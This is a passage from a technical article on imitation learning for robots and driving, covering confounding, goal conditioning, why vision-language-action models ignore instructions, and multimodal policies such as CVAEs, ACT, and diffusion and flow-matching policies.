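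DAgger produces the same kind of data if its policy receives histories. Swamy and colleagues prove that its average loss per step over a very long run is at most the recoverability constant times its eventual error. Errors it makes before identifying θ have a negligible effect on this average. For cloning, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from the whole run. This bound is tight in some problems, so a clone's first few guesses can keep adding to its loss. To match the demonstrator in the long run, DAgger needs the history to eventually reveal θ, and its early mistakes must be ones the demonstrator could recover from.

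Vuorio and colleagues' method doesn't require a demonstrator to be available during training. Their clone explores the environment with a policy that doesn't know θ, and a network learns to summarise each run so that the summary helps predict the next state. Because the exploring policy doesn't know θ, the network can't learn to treat its actions as evidence of θ. The network then estimates θ for each recorded demonstration, and ordinary cloning trains a policy that takes the estimate as an input.

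Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped, a runner with a hidden target speed and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. It clearly beat naive cloning on all three, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. The method requires access to the environment and a θ that stays fixed throughout a run, and it does not fix ordinary covariate shift. They also prove that recorded demonstrations alone can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and repeatedly visiting every combination of state and action.

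Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations and lets the clone practise until it scores well. Because the clone practises in its own runs, Swamy and colleagues can prove a guarantee like DAgger's. In experiments by Vuorio and colleagues, GAIL, a well-known method of this kind, beat naive cloning on the lander but did worse on the other two tasks. It also failed on the bandit, where a deterministic policy can always maximise the reward GAIL learns, although the demonstrator's policy is random.

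### Causes that the demonstrator sees only in part

A *confounder* is a hidden variable that affects both the actions and what the clone observes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows for both confounders that the expert observes and ones that the expert doesn't. In its example, airline staff set ticket prices using seasonal demand, which they know but the log doesn't record. Operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set their margin, also affect the final price. Because costs persist, they affect both earlier prices and the current one, so a clone trained on the price history learns their influence as if it were part of the staff's policy.

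Shao and colleagues assume that this noise is simply added to the action and that its influence is gone after k steps. The history up to k steps ago, h₍ₜ₋ₖ₎, then tells us nothing about the present noise, which makes it an *instrument*, a variable related to the clone's input but not to the noise. They look for a policy π whose errors are zero on average given that older history:

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | h₍ₜ₋ₖ₎] = 0.

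With 40 recorded runs of 500 steps, this method came closest to the demonstrator in the pricing task, while cloning with or without history scored little better than random actions. Its advantage shrank as k grew. At k = 20 it performed close to a method that ignored the seasonal information, because a history 20 steps old is only weakly related to present demand. Researchers generally can't verify the value of k from data, although *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) proposes statistical tests for choosing valid instruments.

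This correction removes the bias from noise that neither party sees. It still aims to learn the demonstrator's average action given the demonstrator's history, so past actions continue to count as evidence of what the demonstrator knew, and self-delusion can remain.

Another approach uses a causal diagram to decide which inputs the policy should receive. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two successive decisions, where the second is safe if its policy ignores the first action and uses an earlier observation instead. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this to runs of a thousand steps or more by assuming that hidden influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and work the same way throughout.

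In Tagor and colleagues' maze task, a hidden wind disturbs both a four-legged robot and its compass. The compass reading helps to predict the demonstrator's turns until the wind changes. With a changed wind, a robot trained by plain cloning never reached the goal. Cloning without the compass succeeded in 78 per cent of runs in a medium maze and 40 per cent in a large one, while the demonstrator succeeded in 88 and 56 per cent. A method that also let the robot practise in the environment reached 59 per cent in the large maze. They also compared versions of three other learning methods with and without the compass while the wind still followed the pattern in the demonstrations. The two versions did about equally well, so a test under the original conditions would have missed the fault.

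All of these methods work only if θ affects what the clone observes. In the target-speed task, Vuorio and colleagues gave the clone a noisy signal of whether it was running too fast or too slow. A silent passenger gives no such signal, so someone has to tell the clone the destination. Querying a demonstrator is no substitute, because the labels at the junction conflict until the clone knows the destination.

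## Telling the policy which goal to pursue

*Goal conditioning* makes the goal an input to the policy during both training and use. Each training example becomes a triple of observation, goal and action, and the policy learns π(a | o, g) instead of π(a | o). If a passenger names the destination, for example, the clone no longer has to infer it from the streets or from its own past turns.

At the junction, half the drivers turn left to go home and half turn right to go to work. A policy that isn't given the destination can only average the two turns or pick one at random. When the destination is an input, "home" always comes with a left turn, so both squared error and log-loss can fall to zero. The engineer could also train separate policies on the drives home and the drives to work, but each would learn lane keeping from half the data, while a single policy conditioned on the destination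 learns it from every drive.

In *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019) tested behaviour cloning on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of four targets, using 600 demonstrations for each target. A policy trained on all the demonstrations together reached the right target in 133 of 400 trials, and 98 of those successes were for the same target. When the policy was also given a label for the target as input, it succeeded in every trial.

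### What can serve as a goal

The junction example comes from Codevilla and colleagues, who made up for the missing destination by giving the network a driver's command, such as "turn left at the next junction". In one version of their network, the command is simply another input. In the other, it selects one of several output branches, each trained only on frames that carried its command. A passenger or a route planner supplies the command when the car drives itself. Because there are so few commands, each has many examples, but somebody has to translate a destination such as "the school" into a series of turns.

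A goal can also be a picture of the desired result. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy one or more future observations as its goal. For a car, this might be a photograph of the school gate. A picture can be more exact than words, but sometimes it is too exact. Dasari and Gupta note that a goal image is hard to produce when the objects in front of the robot lie in different places from those in the demonstration. They instead gave the policy a video of another robot doing the task, and the policy had to extract what mattered. On 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks, their policy succeeded in 88.8 per cent of trials, against 23.8 per cent for a recurrent network given the same kind of video.

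Most general-purpose robot models take their goal in words. A *vision-language-action model* starts from a network trained on images and text and learns to output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable model of this type.

A demonstrator label, such as the driver's name, is the easiest signal to record. It lets the policy distinguish the driver who always passes the branch on the left from the one who always passes on the right. It doesn't help when one driver's goal changes from trip to trip. It is also awkward for a new passenger, who would have to state a preference by picking a driver to imitate.

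An engineer can use numbers to tell the policy how much each objective matters. She can label each drive with the driver's preference weights or with the scores the drive earned. If she uses scores, she later requests the scores she wants, and the signal is called a *target return*. Drivers seldom know their own weights. Software can compute scores from a log, but only after somebody has decided how to measure speed and safety, because datasets of this kind contain no rewards, as Lee and colleagues note.

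An engineer can also use scores to request behaviour that no set of weights would select. In the earlier table, no weighting of speed and safety makes brisk driving the best option, but she can request its scores of 8 and 4.5 directly. If she requests 9 and 9, which no driver achieved, the data don't determine what the policy will do.

### Using the outcome of a run as its goal

Many logs record no goals. *Hindsight relabelling* takes them from what happened later in the same run. Suppose a drive has 300 frames, and the car is outside the bakery in frame 180. The engineer stores frame 40 as the observation, frame 180 as the goal, and the driver's action at frame 40 as the action to copy. Repeating this with other pairs of frames yields up to 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 examples from one drive. The driver may have been on the way to the school, but the actions from frame 40 onward did lead to the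 bakery.

The label can also be a sentence. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with recordings, without instructions, of robots moving around buildings and streets. They showed a vision-language model sampled frames from each recording and had it describe the objects and their positions, then write several instructions that the robot's path would have satisfied.

Relabelling assumes that whatever came before an outcome is a good way to bring it about. If π_D(a | o) is the demonstrators' pooled behaviour, a policy that fits the relabelled data perfectly learns

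π(a | o, g) ∝ π_D(a | o) · P(g | o, a),

where P(g | o, a) is the probability of reaching g after action a if the demonstrator then carries on as usual. The second factor measures how well the action works, but the first measures only how popular it is.

Suppose 90 per cent of drivers take the level crossing, which gets them to the station within ten minutes half the time, and 10 per cent take the bridge, which gets them there in time on 90 per cent of drives. Of the drives that arrive in time, 0.45/(0.45 + 0.09), or five out of six, use the crossing. A clone given the goal of arriving within ten minutes therefore takes the crossing five times out of six and arrives in time in about 57 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent if it always took the bridge.

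Target returns have the same weakness, with worse consequences. Suppose some drivers overtake a tractor on a blind bend, and one in ten of them meets a car coming the other way. If the safety score depends only on whether there was a collision, the lucky overtakers get the highest scores for both speed and safety. A clone given those scores as targets overtakes on every blind bend and crashes one time in ten. Scoring each drive by the average result of similar decisions would avoid this, but it requires enough of them in the data.

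Accidents and detours are also misleading, but less so. If a driver misses a turning and circles back past the petrol station, the drive becomes a demonstration of how to reach the petrol station, with three wrong turns included in the route.

Some goals are not end states. A driver who goes out to post a letter finishes where he began, so relabelling the whole drive with its end state teaches the clone to leave home when its goal is to be at home. The last frame also doesn't show whether he drove gently or kept off the school's street. Written labels can describe such things if the labelling model notices them. *RoboFollow* (2026) includes a test for robots that act on written instructions. Its instructions specify waypoints and final orientations as well as the object and its destination.

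### Where conditioning breaks down

Giving the policy a goal removes only the disagreement that comes from demonstrators having different goals. Two drivers who both turn left still produce conflicting actions if one squeezes past the fallen branch and the other slows to a crawl. In simulated kitchen tasks, Lee and colleagues found that simple goal-conditioned cloning completed an average of 0.15 out of four requested goals, while their own policy, which can represent several valid actions for one observation and goal, completed 3.78. The two policies also differ in other ways, so the remaining disagreement may explain only part of this gap.

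A more surprising failure comes when the policy receives a perfectly clear goal and disregards it. The reason is that the scene often gives the goal away. Under log-loss, the most that a policy can gain from knowing the goal is

I(a; g | o) = H(g | o) − H(g | o, a) ≤ H(g | o).

Here I is the information the goal adds about the action once the observation is known, and H(g | o) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains given the observation. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robots ignore instructions. Operators usually collect data by repeating one task in one scene, so a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet".

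The entropy of the goal given the observation, H(g | o), is 0.69 nats at a junction where drivers split evenly between left and right, but only 0.056 where 99 per cent turn left. If the destination matters only at the second kind of junction, in 10 of a drive's 300 frames, ignoring it adds less than 0.002 to the average loss per frame. *APT* (2026) argues that training then tends towards the policy that uses vision alone, because it is simpler.

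The bound doesn't make such a policy optimal. Even with a 99 to 1 split, the policy with the lowest possible loss turns right whenever the passenger says "right", and a policy that fails to do so is imperfectly trained. A policy that follows the instruction and one that ignores it fit the log equally well only if every driver at that junction turned left.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions to measure how well it could perform. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same model with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks with four parts. In three parts, each scene is used for only one task, and the policy without instructions scored between 86.0 and 99.6 per cent. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, the same scene is used for several tasks, and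 the score fell to 9.8 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent with instructions. A high score on the first three parts is therefore almost no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

Conditioning can also fail when the data contain the scene and the goal separately but never together. If a clone driving home drifts into the right-hand lane, its camera shows views that only drivers going to work recorded. It may then follow the lane or the goal, because no demonstration covers that combination.

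Robots respond oddly to new combinations of familiar instructions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined instructions about position (top or bottom) with instructions about colour (red or blue). One model, GR00T-N1.6, was right in 100 per cent of cases when the instruction named a position and 5 per cent when it named a colour. Guessing would have been right in about 50 per cent, so the model was using the colour word, but only to choose a direction of movement. "Red" had gone with moving down in training, so the arm moved down wherever the red object was. Sometimes the influences of scene and instruction cancelled out, and the robot stood almost still until random noise moved it one way. This resembles the average of left and right at the fallen branch, except that one of the two influences now comes from the instruction.

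### Tests in which scene and instruction disagree

Researchers test whether a robot follows its instruction by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 50 such tasks, called LIBERO-CF, by writing new, feasible instructions for LIBERO's scenes. They recorded how often each robot completed the requested task and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene.

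In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the name of the object to pick up. They used ten simulated scenes and six real ones, each with six objects. All the alternatives were visible and within reach, and every object in the simulated scenes had also appeared in the training data.

| Test | Model | Did the requested task (%) | Did the original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
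| Fang and colleagues, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| | π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| | π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated | π0.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robots | π0.5 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

Some failures on requested tasks come from a lack of skill. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The object had been distracting the robots, but they still failed more often than not without it. The high scores in the last column are harder to attribute to a lack of skill, because they count runs in which the robot competently did something nobody had asked for.

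The instructions affected the models, but a new request seldom determined which object the arm went for. When Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences, four models' success rates on LIBERO-Goal fell from at least 97 per cent to between 4 and 12 per cent. A simple linear classifier could also identify the newly requested object from the models' internal activations.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, explain this as a competition between two signals inside the network, one for the object the scene favours and one for the object the instruction names. They studied OpenWAM, a *world action model*, which predicts future video as well as actions. They compared its activations on the same image under two instructions to isolate the difference the instruction made. They then multiplied this difference by 32 and added it at the image regions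 showing the requested object. This raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent without retraining, which is good evidence that the instruction's signal was present but too weak.

These tests show how models behave after narrow fine-tuning, and three of LIBERO's four parts are an extreme case because each of their scenes has only one task. Broader training may do better, but many developers fine-tune a general model on a few tasks of their own, and that is when the scene begins to predict the goal. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) observes that the usual tests of generalisation change how the scene looks but rarely test unfamiliar instructions. In one of its own tests, a pad is always on the table. The pad is a distraction when the instruction is to press something and the destination when it is to move something, so the robot has to attend to the verb.

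### Making the instruction count

The direct remedy is to record demonstrations of several goals in the same scene, which raises H(g | o). Ji and colleagues generated simulated demonstrations that start from the same image and differ only in the instruction and the resulting behaviour. Training on them raised OpenWAM's success rate in new scenes from 11.05 to 47.76 per cent.

A few demonstrations of alternative tasks can greatly improve success on them. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. They tested four alternative tasks ten times each. Out of 40 trials, the robot succeeded 3 times with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 times with one of each and 22 times with two. Gains are harder to obtain across many tasks at once. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) raised success from 0 to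 90 per cent with extra data for a single task, but only from 0 to 28 per cent with extra data for many.

Glossop and colleagues generated the missing examples. At points where a recorded robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes another instruction and a short command for it, such as "turn left". A simpler policy that follows only short commands then generates the actions. This policy is less likely to ignore its commands, since they came directly from the recorded movements and predict the action in any scene. In tests with 27 navigation instructions, the added data roughly doubled the success rate. But the robot never visits the places where the generated actions lead, so the data include no observations from there.

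Ji and colleagues propose an auxiliary loss for which a small linear layer predicts, from the model's activations during training, which parts of the image show the requested object. The engineer supplies old images, alternative instructions and outlines of the objects, but no new actions. On LIBERO-CF, success rose from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent for OpenWAM and from 23.5 to 74.6 per cent for another model, InternW0-Δ. Three models were also trained only to press a red button on a real robot, then asked to press a green or blue one. They succeeded in 0, 0 and 40 per cent of trials without the new loss and in 100 per cent with it, though each model had only ten trials.

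The method lowered OpenWAM's success rate on the original LIBERO tasks from 94.0 to 89.2 per cent and made a third model, LingBot-VA, much worse at grasping in one set of placement tasks. It also requires a goal that someone can outline in an image, such as a green button, so it cannot be used for an instruction like "take more care".

A further option is to exaggerate the instruction's effect when the robot acts. Fang and colleagues compute one action a_g with the instruction and another a₀ without it, and execute

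a = a₀ + ω(a_g − a₀).

Suppose a policy would steer 0.8 to the right from the view alone (a₀), and 0.4 to the right when also given the instruction "left". With ω = 3, the car steers 0.8 + 3 × (−0.4) = −0.4, which is to the left. If the instruction had not changed the steering, no value of ω would help. With a separately trained vision-only policy supplying a₀, this method raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. Large values of ω made the movements less accurate.

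### How a current model receives its goal

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a robot model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. They wanted to train it on data of very mixed origin, including failures and runs by earlier models. They warn that naive training on such data averages different strategies together, so they label each example with how the robot did the task as well as what the task was.

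A prompt can contain the overall task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and up to three *subgoal images*, which show what the cameras should soon see. It also contains labels for the length of the run, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake in the current segment. People assign the quality and mistake labels, and the length comes from the recording.

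Subgoal images supply details that the text leaves out, such as how to grip the handle when the instruction is "Open the fridge door". In training, the real subgoal images come from hindsight relabelling. A quarter show the end of the current step, and the rest show a random moment within the next four seconds. Over gaps that short, the demonstrator has little room to take a detour or reach the subgoal by luck. Subgoal images also make the policy's task easier, because it mostly has to work out the movement between two images. Ai and colleagues include them in only a quarter of the training examples. During operation, a separate image-generating model produces a new subgoal whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. A person or another learned policy supplies the text for each step.

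The run-level labels are a form of return conditioning. At run time, the developers always request quality 5 and no mistakes, and set the length to the 15th percentile of recorded runs of that task. Without these labels, the model did worse on all the tasks in the comparison, especially in successes per hour.

Training also leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so that the robot can work without them. Fang and colleagues found that leaving out instructions can reduce success. π0.5's success on one part of LIBERO-CF fell from 24.4 to 3.7 per cent after fine-tuning with randomly omitted instructions. The data may explain the difference, since omitting an instruction does more harm where the scene already predicts the task.

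Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In every recording of clearing a table, rubbish goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub, so they instructed the robot to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when all the data showed food moving from fridge to microwave. They report that π0.7 did significantly better than the company's earlier models on both tasks.

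A quality score from 1 to 5 also depends on which objectives the annotator values. One annotator may give a 5 to a fast run with a few bumps, while another may give it only to a slow, careful one. The length label separates fast runs from slow ones, but no label in the prompt separates careful runs from rough ones of the same length. If the annotators disagree about how much bumps matter, a policy prompted for quality 5 will imitate runs that were scored by conflicting standards.

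## Policies that can represent several valid actions

When neither the goal nor any other input explains why demonstrators acted differently, a policy that outputs a single action can only output a compromise. A *generative policy* instead represents a distribution over actions, which can have several peaks, and samples from it. At the fallen branch, it steers left in about half of its runs and right in the rest. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), recent robot policies are increasingly generative, mostly using diffusion and flow matching. The older designs are easier to understand, and some are still in use.

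### Mixtures of bell curves

In Bishop's mixture density network of 1994, the network receives the observation and outputs a weight wₖ, a centre μₖ and a width σₖ for each of K bell curves. The policy is their weighted sum,

π(a | o) = Σₖ wₖ(o) 𝒩(a; μₖ(o), σₖ(o)²),

where 𝒩 is the density of a bell curve and the weights add up to 1. The loss is −ln π(a | o), the log-loss of the demonstrated action. To act, the policy picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws an action from it.

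Suppose the network has two bell curves at the branch, centred on −1 and +1, each with width 0.1 and weight ½. The loss is then about −0.69 per frame, compared with 1.42 for the best single bell curve. (Log-loss can be negative for continuous actions because a density can exceed 1.) The single curve puts 38 per cent of its samples within half a unit of the branch, while the two-curve policy puts fewer than one in a million there.

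If the drivers always repeat the same two actions, narrowing the curves to a width of 0.01 lowers the loss to −3.0, and narrowing them further lowers it without limit, so the engineer has to set a minimum width. She also has to guess K, the number of curves. If K is too small, one curve has to cover two modes, and its centre ends up between them.

### Picking a cluster, then correcting it

Before training the policy in *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) used a clustering algorithm called k-means to sort all the demonstrated actions into k groups and record the centre of each group. Every action then equals the nearest centre plus a small offset. If a driver steered 18 degrees and the nearest centre is 20 degrees, the offset is −2 degrees.

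The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It receives the last few observations and outputs a probability pⱼ and a proposed offset d̂ⱼ for each group j. If the demonstrated action belongs to group j and has offset d, the two parts of the loss are

−(1 − pⱼ)^γ ln pⱼ and ‖d − d̂ⱼ‖².

The squared error still averages actions, but only within one group, where the actions are close together. To act, the policy samples a group according to the probabilities and adds that group's offset to the group's centre. Since k-means groups whole actions, the policy is unlikely to combine one driver's steering with another's acceleration.

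Multiplying log-loss by (1 − pⱼ)^γ gives *focal loss*, which puts more weight on demonstrated actions that have a low probability under the policy. It also changes the proportions that the policy learns. With two groups and γ = 2, the policy that minimises the loss gives a probability of about 0.69 to an action that 90 per cent of drivers chose. The clone then makes the other choice about three times as often as the drivers did. This helps it cover rare routes, but if the rare action was a mistake, the clone makes that mistake more often.

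In one of the 2022 tests, a simulated robot arm had to push two blocks into two squares. The program that generated the 1,000 demonstrations picked the first block and its square at random. The Behavior Transformer got both blocks into squares in 71 per cent of runs, and none of the six other methods managed it. Shafiullah and colleagues report that some of the others kept switching between modes. But in a driving simulator, where each of the 100 demonstrations passed a building on one side or the other, plain regression reached the goal in 98 per cent of runs, the same as the Behavior Transformer. The regression policy could evidently follow one route even though the data contained two.

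Lee and colleagues point out that the number of groups, k, is hard to choose. If k is too small, one group contains several modes, and if it is too large, several groups share one mode. The k-means algorithm also works poorly on action chunks, which have many related dimensions. Their method, VQ-BeT, therefore learns the groups. An encoder network turns a chunk into a vector x. VQ-BeT then finds the entry e₁ nearest to x in a list of vectors, called a *codebook*, and the entry e₂ nearest to the remainder x − e₁ in a second codebook. A decoder network reconstructs the chunk from e₁ + e₂. The entry e₁ captures the broad movement and e₂ the detail. Two codebooks of 16 entries each can be combined to describe 256 different chunks. The loss at this stage is the absolute error of the reconstruction plus the squared distance between x and the chosen entries.

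A transformer then learns to predict the two codebook entries and a final offset from the observations, using focal loss for the entries and absolute error for the offset. To act, the policy samples an entry from each codebook, decodes their sum and adds the offset.

In 2024, VQ-BeT did best on five of seven simulated tasks, but the regression policy in that comparison was weak. On one block-pushing task, VQ-BeT completed an average of 1.84 of 2 goals, while the regression policy completed 0.11. Datres and colleagues later tested a regression policy on the same benchmark, using a transformer that predicts chunks of ten actions, and it completed 1.99 goals.

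### Adding a latent variable

A *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE) gives the policy an extra input z, a short list of numbers meant to represent whatever made the demonstrator choose one action over another. The demonstrations don't include z, so during training an encoder network estimates it from the demonstrated action a and some or all of the observation o. The encoder outputs a normal distribution over z, written q(z | a, o). A decoder then takes o and a sample of z from this distribution and predicts the action f(o, z).

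At the branch, the encoder can output values of z near +1 for drivers who steered right and near −1 for drivers who steered left. The decoder then receives different inputs for the two groups, so their actions no longer conflict. When the policy acts, there is no demonstrated action to encode. It instead samples z from a fixed distribution p(z), the *prior*, which is usually a standard bell curve, and executes f(o, z). This works only if the values of z in training resemble samples from the prior, so the loss includes a penalty for departing from it:

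|a − f(o, z)| + β KL(q(z | a, o) ‖ p(z)).

The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's curve is from the prior and is zero when they coincide. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Such an input can also be trained without an encoder. Tamar, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2018), in *Imitation Learning from Visual Data with Multiple Intentions*, represented the demonstrator's intention as a random activation inside the network. According to Hsiao and colleagues, the training procedure samples several intentions for a demonstration and updates the network using only the one with the lowest error.

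### How the penalty can erase the modes

If drivers used K routes equally often from the same observation, the uncertainty about which route a driver took is ln K nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) A decoder that always reproduces the demonstrated route has to get the missing information from z. Datres and colleagues use this to show that

I(a; z | o) ≥ ln K,

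where I(a; z | o) is the information that z carries about the action beyond what the observation already gives. Two routes require 0.69 nats and sixteen require 2.77. If the decoder may reproduce the wrong route in a share ρ of cases, the requirement falls to

ln K − H(ρ) − ρ ln(K − 1),

where H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ). With two routes and 10 per cent errors, that is 0.37 nats.

The penalty limits how much information z can carry. Consider a policy that ignores z, and let C be its reconstruction error. Its encoder can output the prior every time, so it pays no penalty and its total loss is C. Training that finds the lowest possible loss cannot end above C. The trained policy's loss is at least β times its KL divergence, because the reconstruction error can't be negative, and its average KL divergence is at least the information in z. Therefore

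I(a; z | o) ≤ C/β.

Doubling β halves this cap. Once the cap is below the information needed to reproduce the routes, the policy cannot reproduce them, however much data or training it gets.

Datres and colleagues checked the limits on simulated tasks in which the policy plans a path round obstacles. In a task with two routes, C was 0.459, so reproducing the demonstrated route 90 per cent of the time required a β below 0.459/0.368, or 1.25. In a task with four routes, the limit on β was 0.365. The table shows the results at several values of β. The error is the share of cases in which the decoder, given z from the encoder, did not reproduce the demonstrated route.

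| Task | β | Information about the route (nats) | Error (%) | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0 | 77 |
| | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 | 97 |
| | 0.1 | 0.57 | 5 | 90 |
| | 0.31 | 0.11 | 31 | 17 |
| | 0.62 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Four routes | 0.01 | 1.27 | 4 | 94 |
| | 0.02 | 0.86 | 22 | 73 |
| | 0.04 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

No run above the limit met the 90 per cent target, but several below it failed too. With four routes, the latent variable carried no information at β = 0.04, a ninth of the limit. Penalties above the limit are certain to fail, but the penalties that work may be much weaker than the limit. A penalty can also be too weak. With two routes, success was lower at β = 0.001 than at 0.01, although z identified the route perfectly. The encoder's values had probably moved away from the prior, so samples from the prior fell where the decoder had little training.

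An engineer can watch the KL divergence during training for an early warning. If it settles below the required information, the policy cannot reach the target unless she lowers β.

Another option is to compare the prior with the values of z from a whole batch of demonstrations instead of with each demonstration's own curve. Suppose the encoder gives left-turning drivers the negative half of a standard bell curve and right-turning drivers the positive half. The combined values match the prior exactly, so there is no penalty, yet the route can still be read from the sign of z. The cap C/β does not apply to this kind of penalty, but there is less control over where each value lies. Across the study's four navigation tasks, one version of this method decoded 72 per cent of the encoder's values into valid paths but only 57 per cent of samples from the prior. With the ordinary penalty, the figures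 were 65 and 61 per cent.

### ACT and its unused latent variable

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a CVAE to control a pair of robot arms. Their policy, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), became one of the most widely used in robotics. The encoder receives the demonstrated chunk of actions and the joint positions, but no camera images. It outputs a latent variable of 32 numbers, which they call the style variable. The decoder receives this variable, the joint positions and the images, and predicts the chunk.

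Datres and colleagues conclude, without having trained ACT itself, that its default β of 10 is likely to yield a policy with one mode. Kang (2026) trained ACT for *The Latent That Never Was*, and the models' reconstruction error was about 0.09 on one of ACT's original tasks, in which a simulated robot passes a cube from one gripper to the other. Using that error as C gives a cap of 0.009 nats, just over 1 per cent of what two equally likely modes require.

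Kang measured how much the decoder relied on z by replacing the encoder's samples with zeros. This barely changed the reconstruction error at the default penalty strength β, or at every strength down to 0.001. These demonstrations may have contained little variation for z to encode, so Kang also generated demonstrations in which a coin flip decided whether the robot handed the cube over high or low, and the early camera images didn't show which. On these, z still barely helped at β = 0.001, but with no penalty it cut the error in the early part of the task by 72 per cent.

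Most of this is irrelevant when the robot acts, because Zhao and colleagues then set z to zero. ACT therefore always produces the same chunk from the same observation, whatever its encoder has learned. *ACiT* (2026), a policy built on the same design, also does this. ACT's reconstruction loss is absolute error, so where z carries no information, the chunk consists of the median action at each step.

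Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found the CVAE essential for learning from human demonstrations. On two simulated tasks, removing it reduced average success from 35.3 to 2 per cent. Kang re-ran this comparison with the original code and images, training each version ten times, and did not reproduce the large drop. Success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the CVAE (95 per cent confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). The cause of the original drop is unknown. Zhao and colleagues' own tests suggest that ACT's success comes from action chunking instead, since lengthening the chunks from 1 action to 100 raised average success from 1 to 44 per cent.

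Sampling z instead of setting it to zero would not alone make ACT represent several modes, because the decoder has learned not to use it. Weakening the penalty does not guarantee a better policy either. On the coin-flip demonstrations, a β of 0.00001 made z very informative, but ACT's success rate fell below that of policies without an encoder. This could be because the robot still sets z to zero, which no longer specifies a clear action for the decoder to produce.

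### Turning noise into an action

Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise with the same dimensions as an action or chunk and change it step by step into one a demonstrator might have produced. They do not need an encoder.

In flow matching, each training step takes a demonstrated action a, a sample u of standard bell-curve noise and a time t between 0 and 1. It mixes them into

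aₜ = (1 − t)u + ta,

which is pure noise at t = 0 and the demonstrated action at t = 1. The network v receives the mixture, the time and the observation, and learns the direction from the noise to the action. The loss is

‖v(aₜ, t, o) − (a − u)‖².

To act, the policy draws new noise a₀ and follows the learned direction from t = 0 to t = 1:

da/dt = v(aₜ, t, o).

In practice, a computer solves this equation in a few small steps. Datres and colleagues use ten, each adding a tenth of the current velocity to the action.

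The loss is squared error, which produced the fatal average at the branch, and the flow network does learn an average. But it averages over the demonstrations that are consistent with the current mixture aₜ, and as t grows, fewer of them are. For drivers who steer −1 or +1 equally often, the perfect network outputs

v = (m − aₜ)/(1 − t), with m = tanh(t aₜ/(1 − t)²),

where m is the average demonstrated action given the mixture. At t = 0, m is 0, so every sample starts towards the branch. At t = 0.5, a sample at 0.2 has an m of 0.38. At t = 0.8, a sample in the same place has an m of more than 0.99, so it heads for the right-hand side. With ten steps, noise that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.35 after four of them, then turns round and ends at 1. By symmetry, noise that starts at −0.5 ends at −1.

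Diffusion policies use a similar procedure. At diffusion step s, training mixes the action with noise ε as aₛ = αₛ a + σₛ ε, where later steps contain more noise. The network in *GR-VIP* (2026), a policy that outputs a robot's forward and turning speeds, learns to predict the noise, and the usual loss is

‖ε − ε̂(aₛ, s, o)‖².

The version that Datres and colleagues tested predicts the clean action instead. Either prediction gives the other, because aₛ is known. To act, the policy starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the clean action â and the noise ε̂, then mixes them again with slightly less noise:

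aₛ₋₁ = αₛ₋₁ â + σₛ₋₁ ε̂.

Chi and colleagues describe a diffusion policy as refining noise into an action with a learned gradient field, which points from any candidate action towards more probable ones. Unlike a mixture density network, the policy doesn't need the number of modes to be specified in advance.

Sampling in steps takes longer because the network runs once per step. In tests by Datres and colleagues on five simulated robot tasks, a flow policy produced an average of 5.9 action chunks per second, compared with 31.7 for a CVAE and 33.8 for regression. An engineer deciding whether to accept the delay should also consider whether the demonstrations conflict at all, which they seldom do in the standard benchmarks.

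### Smooth maps and distant modes

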